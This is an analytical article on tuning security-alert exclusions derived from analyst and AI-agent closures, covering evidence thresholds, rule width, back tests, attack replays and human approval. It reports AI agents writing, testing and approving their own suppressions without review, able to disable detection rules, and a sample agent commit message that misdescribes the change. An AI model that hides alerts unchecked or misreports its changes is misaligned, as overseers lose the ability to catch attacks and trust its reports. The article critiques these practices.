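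The button makes later agreement rates harder to interpret. Suppose an agent and an analyst working separately would agree on 60 of 100 cases. If the analyst accepted the agent's verdict with a click in 32 of the other 40, agreement would reach 92% without any improvement in the agent's verdicts. There is no sign that this happened at Elastic. The button came after the other changes, and the extra context very likely improved the verdicts. But it is unclear from the post whether the 92% includes cases that analysts closed with the button.

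Analysts can remain careful when an agent helps them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts who used a commercial agent, Dropzone AI, were 22 to 29% more accurate in simulated investigations and finished 45 to 61% faster. The study randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the agent, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). However, it used escalated alerts in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding, so it provides little evidence about attacks that an agent wrongly dismisses.

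Elastic could learn more by hiding the agents' verdicts from analysts in a random sample of cases and adding some staged attacks. Until a team does this, its tuning process should treat a one-click closure as an agent's verdict that a person accepted. Elastic's button also tags the case, which may make such closures easy to identify.

### What a run of benign closures can prove

Suppose a share q of the alerts about an entity are malicious. If the cases are independent and everyone labels them correctly, the chance that n closures are all benign is (1 − q)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For two closures, the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22, so the bound is about 78%. Two benign closures are therefore compatible with an entity whose alerts are mostly malicious.

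The evidence is weaker still when closers miss some attacks. If they recognise only a share s of attacks, the bound rises to (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s. The last two columns of the table use roughly the best and worst recognition rates among the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared.

| Benign closures, none malicious | Bound if closers recognise every attack | Bound if they recognise 60% | Bound if they recognise 30% |
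|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | No limit | No limit |
| 10 | 26% | 43% | 86% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.7% | 19% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

These are upper limits, and the true share for most entities is far lower because attacks are rare. But a process that relied only on closures would need hundreds of them to support a strong claim. The invented company's inventory job raises one alert a month, so collecting 300 closures would take 25 years.

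The calculation also assumes that the closures are a random sample of the alerts the rule will hide. Leaving out undetermined cases violates this assumption, since hard cases are more likely than easy ones to be attacks. An attacker violates it completely by choosing when the alerts occur and what activity they show. Even 300 correct closures about svc-inventory are no evidence about the nights after someone steals its password. If the intruder is already using the account and the activity looks routine to every closer, s is close to zero for those cases, and no number of closures sets a useful limit.

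For this reason, checking some closures independently helps more than raising the minimum number of closures. If later closers copy the first verdict, as they did with r.novak, even requiring nine benign closures for each known attack adds no protection. Having a second person investigate a case from the beginning adds some protection. If each investigator misses 40% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same attack is 16%.

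In practice, checkers' mistakes overlap. All five of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared missed the same 26 attack alerts, when about nine would be expected if their errors were independent. The designs shared one model and one set of search tools, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent checkers. Still, 88% of the attack alerts were escalated by at least one design, compared with 60% for the best design alone. A tuning process could therefore set a closure aside whenever any checker disagrees with it, although in this test that policy would also have set aside 14% of the harmless alerts.

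A check has to involve new evidence. One design that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 wrong ones but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. AIDA's separate judge made 31 changes, all correct, but each turned a wrong escalation into a dismissal, so the judge recovered no missed attacks. AIDA missed one attack in the second scenario, where all its reasoning agents had agreed on the same incomplete search.

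### Which closures to count

Counting only people's closures stops an agent from using its own past closures to justify a rule. However, if agents close nine cases in ten, a rule will take ten times as long to qualify. A faster policy is to count an agent's closure once a separate investigation has confirmed it. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, so using it to recheck ten closures would take about two minutes and cost about a dollar. A person should still check one or two of the ten, because people may miss different attacks than agents do and can phone an account's owner, though they are not necessarily more accurate.

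Requiring closures from several analysts protects against one careless analyst only if they work separately. The r.novak closures would have met this requirement, since three analysts made them. A small team may also have to wait months before a second person is on duty when a monthly job runs. It can instead give a colleague one of the old cases with the disposition and comments hidden, which takes only one investigation. The team should expect some disagreement, since even the engineers who labelled the cases in SIR-Bench disagreed with a colleague's label about 8% of the time.

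Closures from one incident should count once, however many alerts it raised. In the PowerShell example, the six benign alerts from the deployment software may all have come from one laptop rollout. If so, they count as one piece of evidence, and the process has to wait for later rollouts before it can propose a lasting rule. The monthly inventory job takes ten months to produce ten separate runs. Analysts have to keep closing the alerts in the meantime, which is substantial work for a noisy rule but little for a monthly job.

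An analyst who selects 40 alerts and closes them with one reason has made one decision, so the 40 closures should likewise count as one at most, and only if the record lists what the analyst examined. Requiring a detailed comment on every alert would prevent bulk closing but could slow analysts considerably. If they worked as quickly as the participants in the laboratory experiment, a 30-second comment would more than double the time per alert, and many analysts would soon write "inventory run" to save effort.

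A team can avoid most of that work by asking for full records only when the process has found a candidate rule. Before anyone considers approving the rule, someone who closed none of the supporting cases picks a few of them at random and has them investigated again. If a case's logs are gone and its record contains no evidence, nobody can check the closure, so it shouldn't count.

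## Choosing whether to write a rule, how wide it is and where it acts

Ten well-documented closures can show that an activity was harmless ten times, but they don't show whether suppressing its alerts is the best response or which future events a rule should cover.

### Changing the activity

lopes.id's *Prepare Your SOC for AI* (2026) argues that some recurring alerts should end with a change outside the security team. In its example, a detection rule raises an alert when anyone signs in to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account as root, the user with unrestricted rights. Root sign-ins should be rare and someone should review each one, so the rule is correct. But it fires every week because someone on the platform team uses root for a task that a role with limited permissions could do.

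If an analyst or a triage agent closed this alert as a benign positive each week, the closures would support an exclusion after a few months, but it would be a poor one because its condition couldn't name the engineer. Everyone who uses root signs in as the same user. The condition would have to use something like the office's network address, so it would also hide an intruder who signed in as root from inside the office.

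lopes.id recommends putting root behind an approval step. The company reserves root for emergencies ("break-glass" access) and grants it for a limited time after someone approves a request ("just-in-time" access). The weekly task moves to the limited role. The detection rule stays as it is, but its alerts become rare again and each one deserves attention. According to lopes.id, using root without an approved request also becomes "structurally impossible", though that depends on nobody having kept a copy of the old password.

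An exclusion takes a minute to write, but this change may take another team several weeks. One alert a week is tolerable in the meantime, but if the activity raises hundreds a day, the security team may need a temporary rule that expires on the date the other team has promised to finish. Without an end date, the other team would be under little pressure to finish, because the alerts would have stopped.

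Some activity has to continue, but a company can still change how it happens. The invented company could restrict svc-inventory to signing in from INV-01. The intruder's sign-ins from WS-212 would then have failed, and even an exclusion for the whole account would have covered successful sign-ins only from INV-01. The company could also install a program on each server that reports the server's software, so no legitimate job would need to sign in to hundreds of servers.

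Microsoft recommends using custom tuning rules, with caution, for known internal applications and security tests. It notes that alerts about expected activity can also help catch real threats.

### Fields that an intruder can match

A rule's width depends partly on how hard it is for an intruder to match its condition. Red Canary's *Configure Customizations* (2026) includes a sample instruction to suppress any threat whose main process is named "BlackBear", the name of a testing program. The instruction checks only the name, so an intruder could match it by giving their own process that name.

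MITRE's *Masquerading* (2020) lists many intruders who have used trusted names. The Carbanak group named malware svchost.exe after a standard Windows program, and LuminousMoth disguised a tool for stealing data as ZoomVideoApp.exe. They may have known nothing about their victims' exclusions. Familiar names appeal both to people who disguise malware and to people who write exclusions, so a disguise can match an exclusion by chance.

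A file's full path is somewhat harder for an intruder to match than its filename alone, and Microsoft's *Common mistakes to avoid when defining exclusions*, a guide to antivirus settings, recommends using it. The path only helps if an intruder can't write to the folder, and Microsoft advises against excluding places such as C:\Temp, where malicious files can end up. Sophos' *Using exclusions safely* recommends allowing a wrongly detected program by its hash, a value calculated from the file's contents. If someone replaces the program with malware of the same name in the same folder, the hash no longer matches and Sophos can still detect the malware. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so the alerts return with each new version until someone renews the rule.

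A condition on a program's verified signer still matches after the program is updated. Software publishers sign their programs with a secret key, and an intruder without the key can't produce a valid signature in the publisher's name. Elastic's *Add and manage exceptions* shows an exception for all trusted processes signed by "LFC". The exception must require a trusted signature because anyone can create a certificate with any name on it. It still covers every program from that publisher, and the signer check would give no protection if intruders compromised the publisher's build system, as they did at 3CX.

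Requiring a managed device offers similar protection for sign-ins. A stolen password works from any computer, but an intruder usually can't enrol a computer in the company's device management. One of Red Canary's samples suppresses alerts about sign-ins from unusual countries only if the employee uses a registered device and passes the company's access policies, so it wouldn't apply to an intruder abroad who had only the password.

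A rule that requires several fields is narrower than a rule on one of them, but each extra field helps only as much as it makes the rule harder for an intruder to match. Elastic illustrates its exception form with a condition on svchost.exe and a machine called siem-kibana. An intruder on that machine only has to name a file svchost.exe, a name that malware already uses as a disguise. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Masquerading via Legitimate Resource Name or Location* (2025) compares trusted names with the file's metadata, hash and parent process (the program that started it), which suggests better fields to combine with a name. An exclusion that requires the usual name, signer and parent process would force an intruder to imitate all three.

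The way a product joins conditions also affects how wide a rule is. Google Cloud's *Configure alert suppression* explains that in Google's SIEM, adding a second value to the same row widens an exclusion, because an event needs to match only one of the values. Adding a second conditional statement narrows it, because an event must match both statements.

The sample exclusions in *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* vary greatly in width. One, for a new remote-support tool, requires the IT department's certificate and an IT workstation, and has an expiry date. Another silences alerts for svc_finance between two and four o'clock every night and has no expiry date. Limiting it to those hours adds almost no protection because an intruder with the password can wait for them. A third covers development systems across a range of 65,536 addresses, although the runbook's checklist includes a warning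 against excluding entire subnets.

### Conditions that differ from the analyst's comment

A learned condition can also be too wide because it omits the analyst's reason. In Red Canary's main example, a customer comments that employees may use Zoom from personal devices, even over a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide where a connection comes from. The customer adds that conditional access allowed the sign-in, "so it's not a concern". Conditional access is a set of policies that admit or block a sign-in based on factors such as the user, the device and the location.

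The suggested instruction is to suppress authentications to Zoom from unmanaged devices, including those from unknown VPNs. It does not mention conditional access.

| Condition | What it would silence |
|---|---|
| **The comment:** the application is Zoom, the device is unmanaged, and conditional access allowed the sign-in | Sign-ins from personal devices that satisfied the policy, including an intruder's |
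| **The suggestion:** the application is Zoom and the device is unmanaged | All of those, sign-ins that no policy checked, and perhaps attempts that a policy blocked |
| **A stricter version:** the comment's condition, and the user completed multi-factor authentication | Only sign-ins where the person also supplied a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone |

The suggestion covers blocked attempts only if the agent counts a failed sign-in as an authentication. Conditional access usually applies after someone has entered the correct password, so a blocked attempt may be the first sign that an intruder has stolen the password.

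The stricter version follows another Red Canary sample, which suppresses alerts about successful sign-ins to Webex and two other applications only if the user completed multi-factor authentication and conditional access allowed the sign-in. However, a hand-written instruction isn't necessarily safer than an inferred one. Another of Red Canary's samples suppresses alerts about sign-in attempts from personal devices when the user passes multi-factor authentication but conditional access blocks the attempt. An employee who forgot the policy would trigger this alert, but so would an intruder who had stolen both the password and the second factor.

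The documented choices are to activate or reject the Zoom suggestion, so a customer who notices that it leaves out conditional access can reject it and write an explicit instruction that includes conditional access.

In the ScreenConnect example from *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, the agent writes a narrower condition than the analyst's comment requests. The detection rule raises an alert when someone runs ScreenConnect, TeamViewer or AnyDesk, which are remote-control programs. The analyst writes that jack.torrance may run ScreenConnect "in our environment" and asks to exclude events where `hostname != "desktop-7xl2kp3"`. Since `!=` means "is not equal to", the request, read literally, excludes events from every machine except Jack's.

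| Condition for silencing an event | What it would silence |
|---|---|
| **The request, read literally:** the machine is not desktop-7xl2kp3 | All three programs, for every user, on every other machine |
| **The request as a line in the detection query:** the machine is desktop-7xl2kp3 | All three programs, for every user, on that machine |
| **The comment's statement about Jack:** the user is jack.torrance and the program is ScreenConnect | ScreenConnect on any machine where someone uses Jack's account |
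| **The agent's rule:** the user is jack.torrance, the program is ScreenConnect and the machine is desktop-7xl2kp3 | ScreenConnect under Jack's account on that machine |

The literal reading would leave alerts only on the one machine where the analyst judged the activity harmless. The analyst probably meant the second reading, since adding "hostname != desktop-7xl2kp3" to a detection query keeps the events from all other machines. The agent's rule is safer than either. If Jack uses ScreenConnect elsewhere, the team will see where from the remaining alerts and can widen the rule then.

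But the sample commit message, which describes the change to reviewers, doesn't mention that the agent departed from the request. It also gives the purpose as "legitimate IT operations", which isn't in the comment. A reviewer who compares the two will find a mismatch and have to work out whether the analyst or the agent made the mistake. The agent should explain in the pull request how it interpreted the comment.

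Even the narrow rule would suppress the alert if an intruder used Jack's account and machine to install a copy of ScreenConnect that the intruder controlled. If the logs record which server the program connects to, the rule could also require that it be the company's own server, so the intruder's installation would still raise an alert.

### Excluding a scanner or raising the limit

An exclusion and a threshold change can silence the same harmless alerts but leave very different blind spots. The port-scan rule in romarsia's Sentinel example raises an alert at ten abnormal connection resets. Suppose the organisation's own scanner causes up to 400 resets per scan and the network has 2,000 other machines.

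Excluding the scanner's address exempts that machine from the rule, while the other 2,000 still raise an alert at ten resets. Raising the limit to 401 also stops alerts on the scanner's normal runs and keeps them for anything larger, but it lets each of the 2,001 machines cause up to 400 resets unnoticed. An intruder on an ordinary laptop could try eight ports on each of 50 neighbouring machines, cause at most 400 resets, and raise no alert. If the rule starts a new count every hour, the intruder could repeat this an hour later.

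Excluding the scanner from the general rule is the better choice here, since an intruder is more likely to start from one of the 2,000 ordinary machines. But a scanner is a valuable target because it often holds passwords for the systems it checks. The company can limit both risks by pairing the exclusion with a second rule that raises an alert when the scanner exceeds 400 resets.

A threshold change suits noise that is mild and widespread. If a faulty printer driver causes 10 to 14 resets on each of 300 laptops, excluding those laptops would exempt all 300 from the rule. Raising the limit to 15 would affect every machine but allow each only a few extra resets. Repairing the driver would be better than either change.

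### Where a rule acts and what evidence survives

Elastic describes four ways to reduce noise, in the order in which they act:

- **Tuning the detection logic** changes which events the rule matches.
- **An exception** acts after the rule has matched an event but before the product writes an alert.
- **Alert suppression**, in Elastic's sense, acts once the first alert exists and groups repeats with it.
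- **Snoozing** pauses emails, tickets and other automatic actions, but the product still creates every alert and shows it in the queue.

Mechanisms that act later generally leave more evidence. After an exception, an investigator finds no alert and must search the original events, if the company kept them. After suppression, according to Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts*, the investigator finds one alert and a count of the others. If the detection rule uses a custom query, the investigator can open all the grouped events from that alert, but for other rule types they can see only the events behind the first alert.

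Grouping repeats is risky when the first alert is harmless and a later one isn't. Google suggests hiding repeat alerts about a malicious port scanner for six hours, which is reasonable once an analyst is dealing with the scanner. But if the analyst closes the first alert as benign and an intruder then uses the same machine, the intruder's scan may raise no alert until the six hours end. Elastic reduces this risk by ending the grouping when the first alert is closed, so the next matching event raises a new alert. This is the default, but an administrator can turn it off.

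An exception can also suppress more than the event that prompted it. Some detection rules look for a sequence, such as a new program file followed by a connection to an unknown address. In Elastic, an exception that matches either event prevents the alert for the whole sequence, so an exception for a noisy installer's filename could hide the connection too. Elastic's form for adding exceptions can also close all existing alerts that match the new one. As with other bulk closures, a tuning process shouldn't count each of these closures as separate evidence.

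When an analyst creates a tuning rule from an alert in Defender, Microsoft explains that the next page offers to add the rule's files and other indicators to an allow list, with those items already selected. The allow list stops Defender from blocking them, so the analyst should clear the selection unless they want to permit the items as well as hide the alert.

Google's exclusions filter out matches before they trigger an alert, and stay active until someone disables them. In the Google forum thread *How do SIEM exclusions work?*, ar3diu (2025) asked whether a detection would still be visible. A community manager quoted an older description, in which exclusions keep events from being evaluated, and inferred that no detection would occur. The two descriptions differ slightly on where the exclusion acts, but under both, the analyst has no detection to find.

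That loss can affect other rules. Google's composite rules look for combinations of detections from simpler rules, and Google says to place exclusions on the simpler rules. If a team excludes svc-inventory from a sign-in rule, any composite rule that depends on that detection loses one sign of an attack. Closing the alert afterwards would remove it from the queue but leave the detection available to composite rules.

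Microsoft's built-in tuning for Office 365 suppresses alerts after they are created. The first 12 rules cover informational and low-severity alerts, including those for spam reports from users and requests about quarantined messages (McCann, 2026, *Microsoft Rolls Out New Defender XDR Alert Tuning to Ease SOC Fatigue*). Microsoft says that automated investigations continue while an alert is suppressed, and that the alert becomes active again if an investigation finds malicious or suspicious activity.

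Reopening an alert after an investigation can correct a wrong suppression, which isn't possible with an exclusion, but only if the investigation recognises the attack. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* says that only selected alerts are investigated immediately. Microsoft describes reopening only for built-in rules, so a team shouldn't assume that custom rules do the same. Endpoint rules that reclassify alerts as "behaviors" still leave records, which Microsoft says analysts can use for investigation and hunting.

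A suppression rule that keeps the alert can still prevent other software from examining it. Microsoft's phishing triage agent doesn't classify alerts that tuning has suppressed. Microsoft therefore tells customers who use the agent to disable the built-in rule that resolves alerts about user-reported emails, and any custom rules that do the same.

Elastic's security team closes many alerts after a fresh check on each one instead of adding a fixed exclusion. For alerts from services such as AWS and GitHub, a workflow runs up to 16 queries to check whether the source address belongs to the company. One looks for a sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours that Okta, the company's login service, rated as low risk. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert and tags it with the reason, but the alert remains searchable. The workflow does not use a language model.

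The Okta check needs recent evidence each time it runs. If an employee works from a hotel for two days, a fixed exclusion for the hotel's address would still apply to another guest a month later, but the Okta check would stop finding a match within a day of the employee's last sign-in.

However, the published query compares only the address. If an employee and an intruder used the same hotel network on the same day, the employee's sign-in could close an alert about the intruder. The query also doesn't check whether the sign-in succeeded. Requiring the same user and a successful result would fix both problems but would leave more alerts open for accounts that don't use Okta. Since a match on any one of the 16 queries is enough to close an alert, each query the team adds widens the closing rule.

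| Where the rule acts | Examples | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before an alert exists | Tuned detection logic, Elastic exceptions, Google exclusions | Original events, for as long as the company keeps them |
| After the first alert | Elastic's alert suppression, Google's throttling | The first alert; in Elastic, also a count of repeats |
| After each alert | Defender's built-in tuning, Elastic's closing workflow | The alert or a behavior record; Elastic adds a reason |
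| At notification | Elastic's snoozing | Every alert, still in the queue |

lopes.id objects to closing alerts after detection if the detection rule could have made the same distinction. A playbook that can prove an alert false shows that the detection is wrong, and repeated fixes in playbooks create a second set of detection logic that nobody reviews. lopes.id would close alerts automatically only on facts the detection rule can't look up, such as a change ticket, and would give every closing rule an owner and an expiry date.

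That is right for false positives, which have little value as evidence. A benign positive may become important if someone later discovers an intruder, so it is often worth letting the rule raise the alert and then closing it, even if an exclusion could use the same condition. The team can keep its closing rules under version control and review, which answers most of lopes.id's objection. A very noisy rule may still need an exclusion because of the cost of storing and checking every alert.

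Sometimes only a person can supply the missing fact. lopes.id suggests that the playbook send the question to the user's colleague or manager, who then checks with the user in person or by phone, because an intruder may control the user's email and chat. People tend to approve these requests because saying yes takes two seconds, so an approval should close the alert only if an independent record, such as a matching change ticket, supports it.

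The inventory job raises only one alert a month, so the company can keep every alert. A playbook could close the alert if svc-inventory signed in from INV-01, the scheduler shows that the job was running, and every server the account reached is on the job's list. The alert would stay open if an intruder used the account from WS-212, or used it from INV-01 to reach a file server that isn't on the list.

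## Testing and approving a proposed rule

A narrow, carefully worded condition can still hide an attack, so it is best to test a rule before it takes effect. In the public rule collection that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied, maintainers made 76% of all removals within a year of adding the exclusion and hardly any after the second year. A team can run three tests: a back test, which takes minutes; a replayed attack, which takes hours; and a trial in which the rule marks alerts without hiding them, which takes weeks. Running them in that order makes sense because the faster tests can reject a bad rule early.

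### Back tests

A back test counts the past alerts that a rule would have removed. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Configure rule exclusions* described an optional test over the past two weeks of detections, but Google Cloud now gives the period as 30 days. The *Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow* also uses 30 days.

A test can find only the alerts from the period it covers. The invented company's inventory job runs on the first night of each month, so a test run on the 20th over the previous two weeks would find none of its alerts. An engineer who saw that the exclusion removed nothing might think the condition was too narrow and widen it. For new detection rules, Elastic's *Validate and test rules* suggests a preview over 7 to 14 days because that covers weekdays and weekends. A preview of that length would include nightly noise but can miss a monthly job.

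Back tests are good at exposing conditions that match more than their author intended. If an engineer expects an exclusion to remove 12 alerts and it removes 300 in the test, the condition probably contains a mistake. But a back test can't show that the closures used to derive a rule were wrong.

Suppose the company has a detection rule that raises an alert when someone deletes a shadow copy, a disk snapshot that Windows keeps so that people can restore older files. Ransomware often deletes these snapshots before it encrypts anything. The company's backup program also deletes the oldest snapshot when a disk is nearly full, using the account svc-backup. In 30 days, the rule raised 74 alerts. Analysts closed the 71 about svc-backup and the two about administrators as benign positives. They closed the remaining alert, about another account, as a true positive.

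The tuning process proposes a rule that excludes svc-backup. In the back test, the rule removed 71 of the 74 alerts (96%) and kept the true positive, so it passes.

However, two of the 71 closures were wrong. One afternoon, an intruder used svc-backup from a command prompt to delete snapshots on two file servers, and the analyst on duty closed both alerts because he or she recognised the account name. If the back test adds one point for each benign alert the exclusion removes and subtracts 50 for each attack, the exclusion scores 71 with the recorded dispositions but 69 − 100 = −31 with the correct ones. The back test counts both attacks as benign because it uses the dispositions from the same closures that produced the rule.

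Testing the rule on a different month would show whether the noise continues, but it might not reveal mistaken closures, because the same analysts probably closed that month's alerts with the same habits. The runbook's recommended check against historical true positives is generally useful, but the exclusion would pass it too because the only true positive on record involved another account.

A reviewer can learn more from a list of the removed alerts than from a count. In the example, 69 of them came from the backup program at night, and two came from a command prompt in the afternoon. Sorting the list by program or by hour would make those two stand out.

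### Replayed attacks

In a replay, the team feeds in logs from a recorded attack or runs a harmless simulation on a test machine. The team already knows that the activity is an attack, so the test doesn't depend on past verdicts. Contreras's *TOTAL-REPLAY* presents a tool that sends recorded attack logs straight into Splunk, so the team doesn't have to build a lab for every test. Threatest, a tool from Datadog Security Labs, simulates an attack and fails the test if the expected alert doesn't appear in time. One sample test simulates the theft of a disk snapshot from AWS and allows 15 minutes for the alert, and the sample run passed in 92 seconds.

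GitLab's *Atomic Testing* compares atomic tests to the unit tests that programmers rerun to check that software still works as expected. Teams mostly use atomic tests to check that a detection works. For example, *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes Sublime Security's agent, which writes email detection rules and tests each one against the malicious message that prompted it. A team that keeps these messages can rerun the tests whenever someone proposes an exclusion.

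A stock attack recording rarely tests an exclusion because its account and machine names don't match the excluded ones, so it raises the same alerts as before. To test the exclusion, the team has to put the excluded entity into the attack, either by editing the recorded logs or by running the simulation under the excluded account. The team then runs the detection on the attack with and without the exclusion.

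The company tests the proposed svc-backup exclusion with a recording of ransomware that deletes all snapshots and then encrypts files. A second detection triggers when many files are renamed in quick succession.

| Attack | Alerts without the exclusion | Alerts with the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording, under an administrator's account | Snapshot deletion, mass renaming | Snapshot deletion, mass renaming |
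| Same recording, edited to use svc-backup | Snapshot deletion, mass renaming | Mass renaming only |

The exclusion fails the test because the company would receive an alert about the second attack only after the intruder had destroyed the snapshots and started to encrypt files. If the edited recording had raised no alert even without the exclusion, the comparison would have proved nothing, because the logs might have arrived in the wrong format or the detection might have been broken.

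The team narrows the condition so that it matches only when svc-backup is running the backup program with its publisher's valid signature. The edited recording raises both alerts again. The back test now removes 69 alerts instead of 71, leaving the two for the afternoon deletions from the command prompt. Someone investigates those two properly and discovers the intruder.

Any exclusion will hide an attack that matches every field in its condition, so the team has to decide before testing what its simulated intruder can do. A reasonable minimum is that the intruder has the password of every account named in the rule and can run programs under any filename. If those abilities are enough to avoid the alert, the team should reject the rule. For a stronger intruder, such as one who controls a backup program that the rule excludes, the team can record which other detections still fire and let the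 approver judge whether they are enough.

A suppression written in plain language needs to be replayed several times, because the agent that interprets it may not decide the same way each time. If the agent wrongly suppressed a certain attack one time in ten, there would be a 35% chance that all ten of ten replays raised the alert and the test missed the error.

### A trial that marks alerts

In a trial, the rule tags every alert it would have hidden, but the alerts stay in the queue and analysts close them as usual. Ideally, analysts don't see the tag until they have reached a verdict, since it might sway them.

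Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* recommends this kind of trial for the company's alert analysis workflow. Until someone turns on automatic closing, the workflow only adds its verdict to each alert as a note. Elastic suggests starting with a few well-understood detection rules and comparing the notes with what analysts would have decided. In a product without this feature, an engineer can save the rule's condition as a search and run it every day.

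Leaving a rule switched off does not test it. For example, a customer who leaves a Red Canary instruction at "Needs Review" learns nothing about which threats it would have hidden.

Elastic's *Tune detection rules* describes a compromise for authorised activity. An engineer excludes the authorised user or program from the original detection rule, then makes a copy that covers only that user or program and has a lower risk score. The activity still generates alerts, but they no longer appear in the high-priority queue. This works as a trial only if somebody still reads the low-risk alerts.

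In a 30-day trial, the invented company's revised rule marks 70 alerts, 69 of them for ordinary nightly deletions. The other is from a Tuesday afternoon, when an administrator who was retiring a server used the backup program's console to have the program delete all of that server's snapshots. The deletion was harmless, but an intruder with access to the console could have done the same, and neither the back test nor the replay had covered this case.

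The team therefore adds a third condition, that the program deletes only the oldest snapshot. It runs another back test on the new version and replays an attack from the console, but doesn't need another trial, because a narrower rule can only match alerts that the wider version had already marked. Widening the rule would have meant restarting the trial.

Short trials often miss rare events. If something happens at random about once every 90 days, the chance that it occurs during a 30-day trial is about 28%. A 90-day trial raises the chance to 63%, but the company's analysts would have to keep closing about 70 alerts a month during the trial. For the inventory job, they would have only three alerts to close over the 90 days.

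### LimaCharlie's unattended suppression

AI agents can directly operate LimaCharlie's security platform. *Agentic AI Security* (Ballmer, 2026) demonstrates how an agent can suppress noisy alerts there without anyone approving the individual steps. A single prompt asks the agent to find the three noisiest rules in a demonstration environment and investigate them. If the agent is highly confident that the activity is benign, the prompt tells it to create a false positive rule for each, then "apply it and test it to make sure it is working".

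The agent ranked the detection rules by alert frequency, investigated the top three, wrote the suppressions, applied them and tested each one. Ballmer says this takes seconds, whereas analysts would need most of an hour.

The agent picked candidates for suppression by how often they occurred, then judged them by investigating them itself. Ballmer doesn't mention recorded closures, so strictly speaking these aren't rules learned from past closures. An agent that works this way wouldn't inherit analysts' old mistakes, but it also wouldn't take old true positives into account. One agent also investigated, wrote the rules, tested them and approved them in a single run.

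The test Ballmer describes confirms that suppression works. The flawed exclusion for svc-backup would have passed it, and so would a rule that hid every alert in the environment. Ballmer describes no test of whether the three detections could still catch an attack.

Such a test matters particularly on this platform because its false positive rules can be very broad. According to LimaCharlie's *False Positive Rules*, they apply to detections from all of a customer's detection rules. One sample condition names only the machine web-server-2, so it hides every detection on that machine. A condition meant to silence only one noisy detection also has to name that detection. An expiry date is optional, and the demonstration's prompt didn't ask for one.

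LimaCharlie's platform already has the parts for a better test. In April 2026, a second post by Ballmer in the same series described a system designed by David Burkett, a researcher at Corelight Labs, in which agents write detection rules from threat reports. The system then runs small attack simulations from a collection called Atomic Red Team on a test machine to check that each new rule fires. Burkett also recommends having a fresh agent, which hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning, do the checking. Repeating the simulation after adding a suppression would show whether the detection still worked. Even in this system, an agent can disable a rule that raises too many false positives, which hides more than any exclusion would. Ballmer mentions no test of what the team would then miss.

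Others at LimaCharlie are more cautious. At a workshop the company summarised on its website, its engineer Ken Westin said he would not let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write rules and deploy them to production automatically. He gave it a disposable environment and read each rule himself. He still thought agents were a good way to suppress benign alerts across hundreds of customers. *detection-tuner* is a set of agent instructions from refractionPOINT, the GitHub account that publishes LimaCharlie's software. An agent following them analyses seven days of detections and asks an operator to approve each deployment. Whether a person approves the suppressions therefore depends on how the customer sets up the agent.

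### Whether a person should approve each rule

An approver reviews proposed rules, which are far fewer than alerts. The runbook's sample dashboard shows 15 tuning changes in a week, which an engineer could review in two and a half hours at ten minutes each. Supporters of automatic application point instead to alert volumes that people can't handle. One SOC that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. The argument for automatic application is stronger for a company that monitors many customers. Three proposals a week from each of 300 customers would take 150 hours a week to review at the same rate.

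A second argument is that people soon start approving requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

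In this experiment, people blocked only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting an employer's network. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely had nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people read requests more carefully when they are fuller and less frequent. A proposed exclusion resembles a plan more than a single command. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

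An exclusion would also be harder to check automatically than the commands in the experiment. Those commands were clearly dangerous from their text, whereas an exclusion for svc-backup looks reasonable unless the reader knows that two of the closures were wrong. *Detection Testing & Validation*, a guide for detection engineers, argues that AI-written detections are safe to automate only if the AI that writes them can also run tests that catch its bad output. But an agent that considers svc-backup harmless may not simulate an attack with it. The team should therefore build that test into the deployment process, so that the agent can't omit it.

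AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that people asked to review every action start approving without checking, while an agent with no review has unlimited autonomy. It recommends pausing the agent only where a person's judgement would change the outcome. A security team could let a narrow exclusion take effect automatically if it passed the replay and expired within a few days. A person would have to approve permanent rules and any rule about an account with wide access. If nobody responds in time, the alerts should stay visible.

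Elastic's approach also reduces the number of decisions. Once the trial results are reliable, Elastic advises customers to turn on automatic closing for high-confidence false positives one detection rule at a time. The team then makes one considered choice about each detection rule instead of hundreds of quick ones about its alerts, and if it starts missing attacks, it knows which change to suspect first. However, Elastic judges reliability by whether the results match how analysts decide, which is circular in the same way as a back test.

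Elastic also tells customers to watch for missed true positives more closely than queue length. The runbook lists four measures of success: the reduction in false positives, the number of rules tuned each week, the share of changes made automatically, and how often someone reverses one. None of these counts missed attacks, so a team using them could mistake the svc-backup exclusion for a success.

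In Red Canary, only administrators can approve a proposed suppression or view, create or change customizations. This stops an ordinary analyst, or an intruder using that analyst's account, from activating a suppression. But Red Canary's instructions don't prohibit administrators from approving suppressions inferred from threats they closed themselves.

Thijs Lecomte, a consultant who leads a SOC team, recommends on Practical 365 that a mature organisation discuss every exclusion and deploy it through a version control system such as Azure DevOps. The system can hold a change until at least one other person approves it, and it keeps a record of each change and its approver.

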